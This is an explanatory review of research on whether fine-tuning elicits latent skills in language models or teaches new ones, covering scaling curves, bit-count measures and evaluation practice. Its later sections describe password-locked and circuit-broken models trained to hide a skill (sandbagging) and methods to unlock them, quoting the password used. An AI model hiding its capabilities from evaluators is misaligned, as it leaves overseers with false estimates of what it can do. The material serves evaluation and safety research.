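Zhou and colleagues saw a plateau when they scored general answers for helpfulness. Raghavendra and colleagues scored accuracy and found none. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that combine two facts. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as

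P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant for each model and task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by 10^0.2, or 1.58. A model at 20% with 100 examples would reach 32% with 1,000 and 50% with 10,000. The formula must fail eventually, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The trend was similar on GSM1k, a private counterpart to GSM8K, so leaked test problems are unlikely to explain it.

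GPT-4o then sorted the wrong answers by type. Formatting errors had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, while errors of reasoning and arithmetic kept falling. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is at best an over-simplification. The correlations they also cite add little evidence, because on mathematics the total number of mistakes correlated only slightly better with reasoning errors (r² = 0.98) than with formatting errors (0.93), and each figure is based on four levels of training.

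Even when fine-tuning reduces reasoning errors, it may only be eliciting existing capability. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 5% to 60%, accuracy improves greatly on something the model could already do. To distinguish this from new skill, an evaluator has to check whether the base model could already solve the newly solved problems at least once in k samples, for large k.

Fine-tuning more clearly teaches a model something when it adds new facts. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training data ended. Fine-tuning on them raised the base model's accuracy on direct questions about the events from 8% to 65%. A model first trained on multi-step questions gained less, rising from 32% to 81%. Its advantage was larger when the event appeared in the prompt and the question needed a further step, where it scored 71% against 34%. The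 earlier training seems to have helped the model use new information more than store it. The hypothesis is that almost all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, so a hundred added facts do not contradict it, but they show that fine-tuning can supply content as well as format.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, accepts that later training draws out what a base model already has, but he rejects the word "superficial". In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (2025), he argues that a few thousand examples can change a model's chat scores substantially, but that this doesn't carry over to harder skills. His main counterexample is reinforcement learning, after which base models write out a full chain of thought and score higher on many reasoning tests. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also suggests that reasoning may be less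 superficial than the chat studies implied.

Part of this disagreement is about words. s1 supports the hypothesis if long, self-checking reasoning is a format, but counts against it if such reasoning is a capability. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that terms such as "capabilities" and "formats" never had precise definitions, and restates the hypothesis in terms of program length.

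### Running a small-data experiment

An evaluator can use the following procedure to test what a base model can do with a little training and whether the training elicited the skill.

1. Measure the base model with its best free prompt. Include a version with a few of the training examples pasted in, which shows what they achieve without any change to the parameters.
2. Train on sets of about 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 examples, each containing the smaller ones. Raghavendra and colleagues started at 100, by which point the model had already learned most of the format. Repeat the sizes up to 100 with at least three different draws, because one unusually useful example can change the result. Zhou and colleagues found training of their 7B model more stable with 2,000 examples than with 1,000, so an early failure in a small model may not mean much.
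3. Collect demonstrations of the same problems from the base model itself, from people and from a stronger model. Keep only the base model's verified solutions. If these work as well as the stronger model's, the teacher added little. Then train once on examples from an unrelated subject in the same layout, to find out how much of the gain comes from format.
4. Hold out whole kinds of task as well as individual problems, for instance by training on algebra and testing on geometry and logic puzzles. Remove overlaps with the test set; Muennighoff and colleagues searched for shared sequences of eight words or tokens. If people write the prompts, different people should write the training and test sets. Zhou and colleagues did this, but admit that contact between the two groups had left them with some shared assumptions.
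5. Reserve another 50 or so problems for deciding when to stop training, and decide by the score on them. In LIMA's training, perplexity on held-out text got worse while the answers got better. Three passes over ten examples may barely change the model, so allow the small sets more passes.
6. Plot accuracy against the number of examples on a logarithmic axis. Add curves for the held-out tasks and for the share of answers in the required format, and horizontal lines for the best-prompt score, the base model's pass@k and the reference model.

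Suppose the best prompt scores 30% and the reference model 60% on each of two skills. Fine-tuning on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples raises the score on the first skill to 42%, 54%, 56% and 57%, and on the second to 33%, 39%, 47% and 57%. Both end with 90% of the gap recovered, but the first curve suggests elicitation because 80% of the gap is recovered with only 100 examples, compared with 30% for the second.

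| Shape of the curve | Likely meaning | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Rises within 100 examples, then levels off, on held-out tasks too | Elicitation | Whether the base model's samples already solved the same problems |
| Accuracy rises only as fast as correct formatting | The model learned the layout | Accuracy among answers the checker could read |
| Rises steadily through thousands of examples | Teaching, or rare successes becoming reliable | The base model's pass@k on the newly solved problems |
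| Rises on the trained tasks only | A narrow lesson or memorised answers | New problems of the trained kind |
| Stays flat, then rises with thousands of examples | The skill was probably absent | Whether training on the small sets was stable |

A fast rise in performance can be misleading, because one example may be enough to teach the model something new. If a demonstration states the rule of an invented cipher, a capable model could apply it to every later message, even though its pre-training data contained nothing about that cipher. The best safeguard is to fine-tune on the base model's own solutions, since they cannot contain a rule it never had. Evaluators can also test the procedure on password-locked models, which researchers train to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password. The evaluators then know in advance that the model has the skill.

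## Counting bits to tell elicited skills from taught ones

A model's accuracy can rise from 0% to 60% after fine-tuning whether the skill was latent or absent beforehand, so evaluators can't use accuracy to distinguish the two cases. Pass@k helps only if the latent skill appears within the number of samples the evaluator can draw.

Researchers have therefore tried to measure how much information the training supplied. Counting examples gives only a rough answer, because a yes-or-no label and a 5,000-token solution each count as one example. Bits are a finer unit. One bit is enough to pick between two equally likely options, and n bits are enough to pick among 2ⁿ. If a few hundred bits of training can make a model solve a wide range of mathematics problems, nearly all of the mathematics must have been in the model before the training.

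### The shortest program that works

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, by Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a chosen score on it. If the program can also read the weights θ of a model, the definition becomes

C(T, δ | θ) = length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given θ

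A program that solves 90% of primary-school word problems without using a model would presumably be very long, because it would need its own rules for understanding English, planning a solution and doing arithmetic. If the program could call a good model, it might need only a short prompt. The difference between the two lengths is the information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that many tasks that otherwise require a long program require only a short one given a pre-trained model.

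No general procedure can find the shortest program that works, but the length of any working program is an upper limit on the shortest length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built such programs in three ways.

| Method | What the program contains | What most of its length consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Compressed instructions or worked examples | The compressed prompt |
| Data | Compressed training examples, with code that fine-tunes the model on them | The compressed examples |
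| Adapter | The weights of an adapter that the researchers trained beforehand | 16 bits per weight, or fewer in a variant that also learns how precisely to store each one |

The model itself compresses prompts and data. A token to which it gives a probability of 1/8 takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and a token with a probability near 1 takes almost none. Text in the model's own style therefore takes fewer bits than an unfamiliar demonstration of the same length. Adapters take many more bits than either: the small adapter described at the start, with 65,536 numbers for a single weight matrix, would take about a million bits, or 131 kilobytes.

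The experiments used SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and two Olmo3 models, with 7 and 32 billion. Before adaptation, the models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the larger Olmo3 model's score to 72.2%. That length includes the Python script, and the shortest script in the study was 2,080 bits, so less than 300 bytes of the program can have held information about the task. A program of 151 kilobytes, about 275 times as long, raised the score to 78.4%, and still longer programs brought no substantial improvement.

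The curves for other tasks were similar. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3 model from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as "do not use commas", the models needed about 1.25 megabytes to reach their best scores.

Prompts usually gave the best results among the shortest programs, small training sets among those of middle length, and adapters among the longest. LIMA's thousand examples and Lin and colleagues' prompt therefore lie on the same curve, at different lengths. The curve also weakens one objection to the hypothesis. Chen and colleagues concluded that mathematics was partly deep knowledge, because retraining a model's last layer did not recover all of the gain. But when Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied that method to Olmo3-7B, the resulting programs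 were less accurate than others that used fewer bits.

### Why base models need longer programs

The same study compared checkpoints from different points in training. The best program found for Olmo3-7B scored 1.1% on GSM8K when the model had random weights and 67.6% after pre-training. This is good evidence that the ability the short programs elicited came from pre-training. The contrast was smaller on IFEval, where the score rose from 26.6% to 68.5%. This is probably because meaningless text can obey a rule about commas by accident.

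However, reaching a base model's best performance took a fairly long program. Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) on GSM8K and 25 million (3.1 megabytes) on IFEval. For the post-trained versions, programs longer than 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) made little further difference.

SmolLM3's base version needed far more, about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (6.2 gigabytes), to reach its best GSM8K score. This figure is almost certainly much too high. Three billion parameters at 16 bits each take about 6 gigabytes, so the program evidently stored a complete new set of weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the size of their GSM8K training data at 3 × 10⁷ bits (about 4 megabytes). A program that contained this data and repeated the fine-tuning could in principle produce the same weights while being more than a thousand times shorter.

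Even with that correction, the comparison fits poorly with the original hypothesis that later training mainly selects a format. Choosing a format should require very few bits. A large part of the improvement on GSM8K did require very few, but the last part required hundreds of kilobytes or more, which is a lot of information for a choice of style. Post-training also raised the best score that any program reached with SmolLM3 from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K, and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Either post-training added some skill, or the base model already had it and nobody found the program that elicits it.

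The comparison cannot settle which, because the two checkpoints differ in more than format. Post-training for both model families included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, so it could have taught these tasks directly. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge this and ran further tests on translation and on a task about logical relations between sentences. Their base checkpoints also predate mid-training (3.2 trillion tokens for SmolLM3 and 150 billion for Olmo3-7B), which may account for some of the drop in program length.

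The revised hypothesis is easier to reconcile with the result because it requires only that many tasks have a short program that reaches a high score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret their findings as support for it. They do not specify how short the program must be or how high the score, because they see no principled way to choose either threshold.

### Information absorbed during training

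A program's length describes the finished product. Excess description length (EDL), which Donoway and colleagues introduced, is computed from the training run itself. It starts from the model's loss on each training example, measured before the model has trained on it. If the model gives the correct answer a probability p, the loss is −log₂ p bits. The formula is

EDL = Σᵢ [loss on example i before the update − average test loss of the final model]

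The final model may have been trained on several passes through the data, but the sum uses only the first pass. The following run has four examples and a final test loss of 0.3 bits.

| Example | Probability of the correct answer | Loss before the update | Excess over the final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.0 bits | 1.7 bits |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.5 bits | 0.2 bits |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.3 bits | 0 |
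| 4 | 0.81 | 0.3 bits | 0 |
| Total | | 3.1 bits | 1.9 bits |

Donoway and colleagues explain the sum with two people, Alice and Bob, who start with identical copies of a model and agree on how to train it. Bob has the questions, and Alice wants him to end up with the same trained model as she does. Instead of sending billions of weights, she sends the answers one at a time, compressing each with the current model. Both then train on that answer before she sends the next. In the example, the answers take 3.1 bits in total. The final model would still need 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 bits for four new answers, so the other 1.9 bits measure what the model absorbed that helps it predict unseen answers.

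How EDL grows with dataset size distinguishes elicitation from teaching. If four more examples each take 0.3 bits to encode and the final loss stays the same, total EDL remains 1.9 bits while the average per example halves, from 0.48 to 0.24. A steady decline in this average is the expected sign of elicitation, because the first examples produce most of the improvement.

Teaching should look different when a skill has many parts. Donoway and colleagues model a task made of K separate concepts, where the model must see a concept once to learn it and then saves Δ bits on every later question about it. Examples arrive at random. After n of them, the average is approximately

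EDL / n = (KΔ / n) × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)]

With 100 concepts and a saving of 1 bit, this gives 0.05 bits per example after 10 examples, 0.18 after 50, 0.30 after 179 and 0.10 after 1,000. The figure rises at first because a model that knows only a few concepts still fails on most test questions, so its final loss stays high. As the model learns more concepts, its final loss falls and everything it has learned adds more to the figure. The peak comes at about 1.8 examples per concept, when the model still lacks roughly a sixth of the concepts.

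### What the toy models warn about

Another toy model uses random training answers to check that the measure does not count memorisation as learning. If each answer is a coin toss, encoding 100 answers takes about 100 bits. The model may memorise them all, but it still needs at least 1 bit for each new answer, so it has learned nothing useful and the EDL is zero. Training for too long can even make the EDL negative. A model that has become confident in its memorised pattern might need 1.5 bits for each new coin toss, which gives an EDL of 100 − 150 = −50 bits.

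Format causes more trouble in practice. Suppose the expected layout of an answer adds 10 bits to a model's loss on the first example and nothing afterwards, while the answer itself adds 3 bits every time because the model never learns to solve the problem. The losses are 13, 3, 3 and 3 bits, the final loss is 3, and the EDL is 10 bits. All 10 bits come from the first example, as they would with a latent skill, but the model has gained no skill. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens of the answer. An evaluator can also put the format in the prompt or teach it separately before measuring.

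One example can also remove a great deal of uncertainty. If a model can already decode messages in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, a single decoded message identifies which of the 25 possible shifts applies. That provides log₂ 25, or about 4.6, bits of information, and the model can then read every message in the cipher. Calling this elicitation seems reasonable, since the model only had to pick among rules it knew. But an invented cipher with an equally simple rule could also take few bits to learn, so a low EDL only suggests that the model already had the skill.

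The measurement also depends on the test set. A rule that saves 1 bit per question on 1% of the test questions lowers the average loss by only 0.01 bits. An evaluator who uses a broad test to look for a rare and dangerous skill could therefore record almost no absorbed information, even though the model has improved greatly on the relevant questions.

### Experiments on elicitation and teaching

*Bits That Count*, presented at ICML 2026, applies EDL to real models on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits in a single example were enough for a model to reach a large fraction of its best score.

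These measurements are hard to check because nobody knows for certain which skills a pre-trained model has. Donoway and colleagues preview companion experiments, including an intervention that avoids this problem. They first taught a model a related form of the skill it lacked, such as multiplication written with an operator, and then fine-tuned it on the target task. The information thresholds in the second stage fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from that of teaching to that of elicitation. Because the researchers had taught the model the relevant knowledge themselves, this change is much better evidence than a comparison between tasks that merely seem familiar or unfamiliar. When they shuffled the training labels as a further control, EDL fell to nearly zero, as the random-label model predicts.

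A small adapter falls behind full fine-tuning once it takes in enough information per trainable parameter. Donoway and colleagues put this point at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicited skills and above 1 bit for taught ones. For the adapter with 65,536 parameters, that is roughly 650 to 6,500 bits for elicited skills and more than 65,000 for taught ones.

The higher threshold is plausible. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimate from controlled datasets that a language model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so an adapter that learns a new skill would start to fail as it nears about that capacity. The lower threshold is puzzling, because parameters that can each hold a whole bit should not run out of capacity at a tenth of a bit. Donoway and colleagues treat the reason for both values as an open question.

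EDL also depends on how the model was trained. In the four-example run, a lower learning rate might give losses of 2.0, 1.6, 1.2 and 0.9 bits on the first pass. If further passes bring the model to the same final loss of 0.3, the EDL is 5.7 − 1.2 = 4.5 bits, more than twice the earlier value for an equally good model. Batch size has a similar effect, because the loss on every example in a batch is computed before the model is updated on that batch. Two EDL values are comparable only if the training settings match, and each should be reported with its variation over several orderings of the data. So far the measure covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it cannot yet provide direct evidence about RLVR.

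### Training a handful of parameters

Limiting the number of trainable parameters is a cruder way to restrict information, but it works with any training method. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, the NeurIPS 2025 paper in which 10 to 100 random parameters recovered up to half of the gap and thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%, fits the share recovered with a logistic curve. Such a curve rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. If N is the number of trained parameters and the curve is drawn on a logarithmic axis, it has the form

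share recovered = 1 / (1 + (N₅₀ / N)^s)

where N₅₀ is the number that recovers half the gap and s sets the steepness. For illustration, a curve that passes through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000 has s = 0.64. It gives 19% at 10 parameters and 81% at 1,000. The paper reports that the relationship held across model families, sizes and types of task, and for reasoning models too.

The 100 parameters were chosen at random, which keeps the bit count low. At 16 bits each, their values hold 1,600 bits. A computer can regenerate a random selection from a short seed, so the choice of parameters adds almost nothing. If the researchers had instead searched for the best 100 parameters among 7 billion, the choice could have added about 2,700 bits, more than the values themselves.

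Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't show how small these numbers can be. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that low-rank adapters recover a median 98% of the gain from full fine-tuning, but these adapters train 3% to 13% as many parameters as the model has. An adapter of that size can store far more information than it needs to select an existing skill, so its success is weak evidence about whether the skill was latent.

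The small counts are evidence of elicitation only if networks without the relevant pre-training need larger ones. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) compares the two on a tiny scale. To fine-tune a small pre-trained language model to classify film reviews, the random subspace needed only 0.43% to 0.62% as many dimensions as there were weights being adjusted, compared with 14% to 32% for small networks trained from scratch. However, the networks and tasks were different, and the paper warns against applying the result to large language models.

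Training settings can also distort the count. *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) found that the best learning rate rises as the number of trainable parameters falls, and that longer training can make up for a learning rate that is too low. An evaluator who reuses the settings from full fine-tuning may see a 100-parameter run fail and wrongly conclude that the model lacked the skill.

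### Reasoning with 26 bytes

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, pushed the count lower with reinforcement learning. Their adapter, TinyLoRA, changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition of W into its most important directions, and the matrices P are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to v_u, and many matrices in the model can share them. Training 13 of these numbers, which take up 26 bytes, with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K. Training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

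Morris and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what each method makes the model store. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict every word of a demonstration, including wording irrelevant to solving the problem. In reinforcement learning, the only useful information is the reward, which carries at most one bit per sample. They drew four samples for each of 7,500 problems and went through the set three times, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits in total, while the adapter stored 208 bits.

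A 208-bit message is too short to teach a model arithmetic, so this is strong evidence that the model already had most of what it needed. It is weaker evidence about base models, because this one had gone through Alibaba's instruction training. Much of the 15-point gain in the first experiment may also have come from the prompt or the answer format. In a separate set of runs trained on harder problems, Morris and colleagues list the untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K instead of 76%, and training 13 parameters raises it to only 91.8%.

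Those other runs include a second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, apparently the base version. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, with the share of the gap to full fine-tuning in brackets.

| Trained parameters | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 13 | 50.1% (66%) | not reported |
| 196 | 53.2% (87%) | 43.7% (29%) |
| 392 | 54.4% (95%) | 52.8% (70%) |
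| 100,352 | 54.6% (96%) | 55.0% (80%) |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 59.5% |

The instruct model achieves two-thirds of the gain from full training with 13 trained parameters. The mathematics model needs several hundred for a similar share and is still a fifth short of the full gain with 100,000. This agrees with the finding that post-training shortens the program needed to reach a given score. The shares are approximate because the scores for no training and full training come from another group's paper, and one of the six benchmarks, AIME 2024, is small.

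Contamination may also contribute. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed fewer parameters than Llama models on GSM8K at every scale, and they note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pre-training.

### Where to draw the line

Bit counts are better at showing that a skill was elicited than that it was taught. If a 208-bit program brings out a skill, then the skill needs at most 208 bits. Failing to find a short program is weaker evidence of teaching, because the set-up may be at fault, as in any failed elicitation. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to shorten their programs by combining small datasets with a few trained weights, and failed. They could not tell whether their programs were already close to the shortest possible or the combination was a bad one.

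A short program can also be very hard to find. Program length and parameter counts measure only the final product, not the data and computation used to find it. TinyLoRA's 26 bytes came from reinforcement learning on thousands of problems with known answers. Someone without those problems would have had no way to find those bytes, so the byte count understates how hard the skill is to elicit in practice.

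The three measures count different things, so a threshold set for one can't be applied to the others. Program length includes the code and the wording of the examples, EDL includes only the part of the answers that improves predictions, and a parameter count measures how much the training could have stored rather than how much it did.

No one has justified a threshold for any single measure either. A megabyte is tiny compared with the roughly 24 terabytes of text used to pre-train Olmo3-7B, but it can hold the text of a long textbook, which could certainly teach a new subject. An evaluator can avoid an arbitrary cut-off by measuring two reference cases on the same model with the same training settings. One should be a skill the model demonstrably has, with only the answer format changed, and the other a body of invented facts it cannot have seen. If the skill under test takes 500 bits, the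 familiar one 300 and the invented facts 200,000, the case for elicitation is strong. At 20,000 bits, the evaluator should report the number alongside both references without classifying the skill as elicited or taught.

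## Testing elicitation on models with a deliberately hidden skill

An evaluator who raises a base model's score from 20% to 32% cannot tell whether the model could have reached 33% or 70%, because nobody knows an ordinary model's maximum score. To get around this, researchers build a model that they know has a skill, train it to hide that skill, and test whether an elicitation method can recover it.

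### Locking a skill behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password.

1. Fine-tune a capable model until it does the task well. For programming, they trained DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter code model on solutions by GPT-4.
2. Fine-tune a much weaker model, usually Pythia-1B, to imitate the first. It then makes a real attempt at the task, though a poor one.
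3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the capable model on answers from both. Prompts with the password get the strong answers, and prompts without it get the weak ones.

The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the weak examples, another phrase replaced it, so the model had to recognise the password rather than just any extra text.

The model can certainly reach the score it gets with the password, so that score is the reference for measuring how much of the gap a method recovers without the password. If a locked model scores 10% without the password, 50% with it, and 46% without it after elicitation, the method has recovered 90% of the gap. The score with the password is not a true ceiling, since further training might raise it too.

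Greenblatt and colleagues locked four realistic skills: writing programs, solving MATH problems, explaining why a piece of code is wrong, and answering questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They used separate problems for locking, elicitation and final testing.

### How few demonstrations remove the lock

On tasks with long written answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. One worked solution cannot teach a model to program, so the skill must have survived the locking. Recovering performance on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a complete solution is more informative than a multiple-choice answer and harder to memorise. A weak model guessing among four options picks the right letter a quarter of the time, so one correct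 letter is poor evidence of which behaviour the trainer wants.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the researchers trained locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often fell far short of their scores with the password, however many answers the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of an Anthropic evaluation of Claude 3 that relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. On the code explanations, even good reference answers left a large gap. The gap closed when the demonstrations came from the strong model, which suggests that the locked model could not imitate the reference answers well.

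Unlocking one skill often unlocked others. After 512 demonstrations from a single area of MATH, the model did as well on the other areas as if the demonstrations had covered all of them. A model locked on both programming and mathematics recovered both after training on one. Unlocking one area also unlocked others when each had its own password, although those locks were weaker from the start. On MMLU, transfer varied by subject. One interpretation in the study is that the model represents "correct" more prominently than "correct in biology", so training it to answer correctly in one area tends to make it answer correctly in the others too.

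### When there is only a score to learn from

An evaluator who has no demonstrations but can check answers can still use reinforcement learning. The simplest method that Greenblatt and colleagues tried was expert iteration. In each of 50 rounds, the model answered each of 640 problems once, and a checker picked the best 64 answers, breaking ties at random. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on those answers.

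How well this works depends on how often the locked model succeeds by accident. At a success rate of 10%, a round produces about 64 correct answers, enough to fill the training set. At 1%, it produces about six, and the other 58 training answers are wrong. At 0.01%, a correct answer turns up about once in 16 rounds.

In the experiments, expert iteration and a related method recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and code explanation, as long as the locked model imitated a weak model that was good enough. They did worse on MATH, where the weak model, Pythia-1B, almost never finds a solution, and failed when the locked model produced random tokens. Fine-tuning first on a few answers of middling quality often helped. The MATH result is relevant to the dispute over RLVR because reinforcement learning largely failed to bring out a skill the model had. A failed training run is therefore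 weak evidence that a skill is absent.

### A lock that resists prompting

*The Elicitation Game*, presented at ICML 2025, introduces a lock that is harder to remove, based on circuit-breaking, a technique developers originally used to stop models from producing harmful text. Circuit-breaking disrupts the internal activations that lead to an output, whereas ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to write something else. The study compares how well prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering remove both kinds of lock. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the model's activations while it runs.

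On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden skill from both kinds of model, while steering failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked against the circuit-broken model. Combining methods seemed to help, but the study recommends fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the access to do it. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) still uses both kinds of model as test cases.

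How well prompting works on multiple-choice questions depends partly on how researchers locked the model. Greenblatt and colleagues included a correctly answered example in the MMLU prompts during locking, which trained the model to answer badly despite it. Worked examples in the prompt were sometimes not enough to unlock that model. But the researchers made no special effort to make the lock resist cleverer prompts, and they consider their models a poor test of prompting in general. An evaluator who wants to compare prompts therefore needs models trained to stay locked under many kinds of prompt.

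### From a planted lock to an ordinary base model

These results look optimistic for a base model that seldom shows a skill. Locking repeatedly trains the capable model on strong answers, always paired with the password. A demonstration then only has to indicate which of two well-trained behaviours to use, which takes about one bit of information. A base model may never have been trained on the skill as a separate behaviour. It has to assemble the skill from abilities it learned across many kinds of text, which could take far more data. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that hidden skills may be less salient in realistic models, and that their results are less informative about innocent elicitation failures than about deliberate ones.

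Other signs also suggest that the planted lock is shallow. On two of the four tasks, fine-tuning the locked model on more of the weak model's answers slightly raised its score, though those answers contained little of the hidden skill. The effect was too small to explain the main results. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) similarly cautions that secrets that arise naturally over several stages of training may be more distributed inside the model, and harder to extract, than facts that researchers plant with a single fine-tuning run.

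Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether the shallowness came from adding the lock late by training 18-million-parameter models from scratch on a toy task. Each model had to apply a series of simple functions to a row of digits, and without the password it applied only half of them. Models that learned the lock from the beginning needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it in a later fine-tuning stage, but they still needed only a small number of demonstrations. This suggests that the shallowness didn't come mainly from adding the lock late. The experiment doesn't address salience, because these models had also practised both behaviours.

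Capability may be easier to elicit from base models than from locked models in one respect. Nobody has trained base models to give poor answers, and their samples often include some correct ones that reinforcement learning can build on. A locked model that imitates Pythia-1B on MATH gives almost no correct answers.

These differences matter when an evaluator uses results on locked models to estimate an ordinary model's capability. Suppose a procedure recovers 90% of the gap on every locked model and raises a base model's score from 20% to 32%. If the same share applies, the base model's ceiling is 20 + 12/0.9, or about 33%. If the procedure recovers only half the gap when pre-training left the skill unexpressed, the ceiling is 44%, and experiments on locked models can't show which share is right.

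### Eliciting skills that people cannot demonstrate

People may not be able to write good demonstrations of a task that a model does better than they do. Redwood Research's essay *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* adds that the best strategy for a model may not be a human one. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, AI agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as human experts, so training such an agent to imitate an expert could make it perform worse.

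Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, avoid demonstrations and human labels altogether. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has a base model label a set of examples itself, for instance by marking solutions as correct or incorrect. It searches for the labels with the highest value of

U = α × (sum over examples of log P(label | all other labelled examples)) − number of contradictions

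where α is a constant. The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which tends to happen when all the labels follow a single concept the model understands. If there are four labels and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the sum is −0.42. If it gives each 0.5, the sum is −2.77, so the search prefers the first set. The second part penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same problem as correct. Without it, the search could label everything "true", which is very predictable and useless.

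The search starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. It then repeatedly picks an example, has the model label it given the others, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if U rises. Early on, it also accepts some changes that lower U, which helps it escape a bad start. Wen and colleagues then fine-tune the base model on the finished labels. The table shows the accuracy of Llama models after fine-tuning on three kinds of labels.

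| Task | The model's own labels (ICM) | GPT-4o's labels | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging GSM8K solutions | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% |
| Judging answers to TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the better assistant reply | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% |
| Guessing which blogger is male | 79.7% | 77.0% | 80.5% |

The reference labels came from crowd workers for assistant replies, from the bloggers' own reports for the task in the last row, and from the benchmark's correct answers for the other tasks. The last task is the closest to a superhuman skill, since five human annotators averaged only 60% on 100 test examples. The base model evidently had the ability, and training on labels it generated brought out nearly as much of that ability as training on the true labels.

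Leaked benchmark answers could have helped the model label the examples, and nobody outside Meta can inspect Llama's training data to rule this out. To test a different explanation, Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted correct labels until they were only as accurate as the model's own. Prompts with these labels worked substantially worse than prompts with the model's labels. The model's mistakes therefore seem to fit its own understanding of the task, which makes them less harmful than random errors.

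ICM still depends on how salient a concept is to the model. Wen and colleagues built poem pairs in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing would lead the model to connect quality with the sun. ICM could similarly miss a skill that a base model has but does not represent prominently, and password-locked models do not resolve this case.

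The method elicits judgements, so eliciting better writing or problem solving takes a further step. The team used a version of ICM to have the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. This assistant's average score from a separate reward model matched that of an assistant trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The ICM-trained assistant scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. On tasks where nobody has the answers, an evaluator could not confirm that a coherent set of labels is correct.

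### How evaluators use these results

METR's 2024 guidelines suggested, but did not require, running the whole evaluation on a locked model and checking that the lock does not change the final score. A procedure that fails this test should not be used to support a claim that a model lacks a skill, because it missed a skill the locked model had. Passing is weaker evidence that the procedure works, for the reasons above.

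Under the guidelines, evaluators should also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Ideally, a second team would then try to find one. The guidelines describe some failures as trade-offs, where a fix for one task may cause problems on others. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task. Evaluators may correct such a failure during the test, or look for a general fix on the development tasks and accept any failures that remain.

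Current guidance places more emphasis on documentation. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, recommend practices to outside evaluators. They warn that poor elicitation can underestimate a model and that overfitted elicitation can also give a misleading estimate. Grading should be the same for every model, but prompts may differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. Evaluators should record every change to the procedure, the reason for it and its effect on the results. AISI also asks its researchers to run a pilot study and report failed elicitation attempts.

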